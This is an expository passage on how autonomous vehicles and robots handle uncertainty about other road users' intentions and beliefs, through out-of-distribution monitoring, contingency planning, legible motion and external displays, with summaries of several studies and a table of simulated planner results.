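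Confidence can also stay high after the person has acted. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot arm whose user pushes it to correct its movements. One user wants it to carry cups close to the table, but the robot's hypotheses about what people want do not include distance from the table. Ideally, the user's push lowers the robot's confidence in every hypothesis. The researchers acknowledge that one of the hypotheses may still explain the push fairly well, so the robot mistakes a missing hypothesis for slight noise. This becomes more likely as the robot's hypotheses can explain more behaviour, and only much more input from the person can reveal the mistake.

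At the side road, a designer could similarly add a hypothesis for drivers who creep forward out of impatience. The model would then fit an unaware driver who creeps forward, so confidence in the model would stay high until she pulled out.

Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, point out that in unfamiliar traffic a learned predictor's forecasts can remain plausible, with no rise in reported uncertainty, while accuracy collapses. They detect this by looking for the moment when the pattern of prediction errors changes. Waiting for more large errors before raising an alarm makes false alarms less likely but delays detection. On three real driving datasets, their method shortened the delay, and they prove limits on both the delay and the rate of false alarms.

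What counts as a large error also depends on where the vehicle is. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found that errors in several real-world datasets alternate between low and high modes. Errors are normally high in a busy city centre, for example. The paper's monitor therefore adjusts its alarm threshold to the current mode, which adds one time step to the delay that any detector has. Neither monitor can detect an error in the model of a driver's beliefs until it causes an error in a forecast of her movement.

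### Preparing for more than one possibility

*Worst-case planning* avoids the delay because it keeps the vehicle safe against anything another driver could physically do, so it needs no belief model. In heavy traffic, however, some driver could nearly always block every path, and the vehicle may stop making progress. Roboticists call this the "freezing robot" problem.

*Contingency planning* is less restrictive. *CoPlanner* (2025) defines a contingency policy as one with the same short first segment for every plausible future and separate branches after it. The first segment has to be safe in all of those futures, while each later branch has to be safe only in its own. Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2024), in *RACP*, choose a plan $\tau$ by minimising

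$$J_{\text{shared}}(\tau_{0:t_b}) + \sum_{\lambda} p(\lambda)\, J_{\text{branch}}(\tau_{t_b:T}, \lambda)$$

The cost $J$ includes lost progress and discomfort, $\lambda$ is a hypothesis about what the other drivers intend, and $t_b$ is the *branching time*, when the plans separate. The planner updates $p(\lambda)$ as the other cars move, and rejects paths whose risk is too high. The car then drives the start of the shared segment, and the planner plans again.

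The researchers compared four planners in 100 simulated runs at a T-junction, where two other cars might turn across the ego vehicle's path.

| Planner | Average progress (metres) | Average closest distance to another car (metres) | Average peak acceleration (m/s²) | Reported collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One path that is safe in every case | 83.2 | 2.08 | 1.2 | 0% |
| Branches, without updating the probabilities | 85.6 | 1.94 | 3.0 | 0% |
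| Branches, with updating | 91.3 | 1.58 | 2.9 | 0% |
| One path for the most likely case only | 96.6 | 1.06 | 1.4 | 3.94% |

A planner that used a single path for every case made about 9 per cent less progress than the full contingency planner. In a separate overtaking test, the planner with a single safe path never completed the manoeuvre, while the contingency planner took 3.8 seconds on average. The contingency planner did this by delaying its decision to brake, but it therefore braked harder and stopped closer to other cars. The collision rate of 3.94 per cent cannot be a share of 100 runs, because that would be a whole number, so it is unclear what the rate measures.

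In every run, the planner's hypotheses included the other drivers' real intentions, but contingency planning can fail if no branch covers the true explanation. It can also fail if the plans separate too early, because the ego vehicle may commit to one branch before its observations show which one is right. With branching times of 2 seconds or less, the planner at the T-junction could not always find a path within its risk limit.

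A designer could use the same method for beliefs, with one branch for a driver who has seen the ego vehicle and another for one who has not. Suppose the ego vehicle is 40 metres from the side road at 30 mph, brakes as hard as Hamlet and Crane's car, and needs half a second to recognise that she is pulling out. It can keep its speed for about 1.1 seconds. After that, it must start slowing down or it will no longer be able to stop in time. But if she stays still, the vehicle can't tell from her movements which branch is right. Unless it gets other evidence, it has to slow down for her, much as a worst-case planner would.

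Covering more hypotheses also takes more computation. Four cars with two possible intentions each produce 16 combinations. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) handles all 16 in a simulated motorway overtake by letting the plan branch at four different times. With only one branching time, the ego vehicle failed to finish the manoeuvre before the simulation ended. But each new plan typically took 2.14 seconds to compute, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 64 metres. Other designs are faster. *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* (2025) reports solving games with up to ten hypotheses orders of magnitude faster than an earlier method, while keeping a fallback path in case the most likely hypothesis is wrong.

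### Changing what the other agent believes

The ego vehicle can also try to change what the other driver believes. If she has not seen it, sounding the horn may correct her false belief before she pulls out. If she is unsure what the vehicle will do, it can move in a way that makes its intent easier to recognise, which roboticists call *legible* movement.

Persiani and Hellström define a legible plan as one that helps an observer distinguish the robot's real goal from other possible goals. To find one, the robot needs a second-order belief, an estimate of what the observer will infer from each movement. Legible plans therefore still depend on a belief model, and if that model is wrong, a plan the robot rates as clear may confuse the person. They also often take longer than the most efficient plan. Persiani and Hellström do not cover cases in which the robot's and the observer's models of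 the task must first be reconciled, for example by having the robot explain itself.

A car that is giving way may have to brake more than it otherwise needs to, so that pedestrians can tell it is yielding. *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model* (2025) models a pedestrian who gathers evidence about whether an approaching vehicle will yield. Comfortable braking can be too weak a cue, and the pedestrian may then take a long time to decide to cross. When the time gap is ambiguous, the vehicle has to yield more conspicuously. Real drivers similarly brake hard and stop short for pedestrians, which is one of the habits that Markkula and colleagues set out to explain.

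User studies find benefits from legible motion, though mostly at walking speed or in tasks without traffic. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, 2026) reports two hallway experiments with 45 people each. In the first, people walked more smoothly when the robot's motion made clear which side it would pass them on than when it made clear where the robot was going. They also rated the robot more competent and less demanding. In the second, legible motion still helped distracted people walk smoothly, although their ratings did not consistently reflect this. Smoother walking suggests that people could anticipate the robot, but it does not show what they believed.

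Robots can also use motion to reveal their own guesses. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a robot that shares control with a person moves so that the person can see which goal it has inferred and, if the guess is right, stop steering earlier. With 15 participants, this reduced the person's effort by 27 per cent but lengthened the task by 12 per cent, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. A vehicle that took an extra second to signal at every junction would also delay the traffic behind it.

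*External human-machine interfaces*, or eHMIs, are displays or sounds on the outside of a vehicle that tell people what it is doing. *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (Marcus, Pitts and Motamedi, 2025) surveyed 153 people online about crossing in front of fully autonomous vehicles. With eHMIs, participants better understood what the vehicles were going to do, felt safer and trusted the vehicles more. They considered visual features, such as text and an external speedometer, more necessary than sounds. Because this was an online survey, the results do not show whether people in traffic would notice a display or interpret it correctly in the second or two before they step out.

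*Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026) reports that designers have proposed many such displays since 2016 but none has become a standard, so pedestrians have no shared code to learn. In the experiment in *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), for example, some vehicles flashed pedestrian icons when they were going to yield and a vehicle icon when they were not. Someone who had not learned this code could take the pedestrian icons as a warning to keep back.

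A correctly understood signal can still create a false belief. If a car stops and displays that it is yielding, a pedestrian may conclude that the whole road is safe, even though a car in the next lane has not detected her. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026) uses eye tracking in virtual reality to investigate how displays interfere with pedestrians' behaviour on multi-lane streets.

The ego vehicle can also misjudge the effect of its own signal. If its belief model marks a driver as aware as soon as the horn sounds, it will be wrong about a driver who is wearing headphones or thinks the horn was meant for someone else. Her response is better evidence, because if she brakes, she has probably noticed. If she keeps moving, the planner should still allow for her pulling out.
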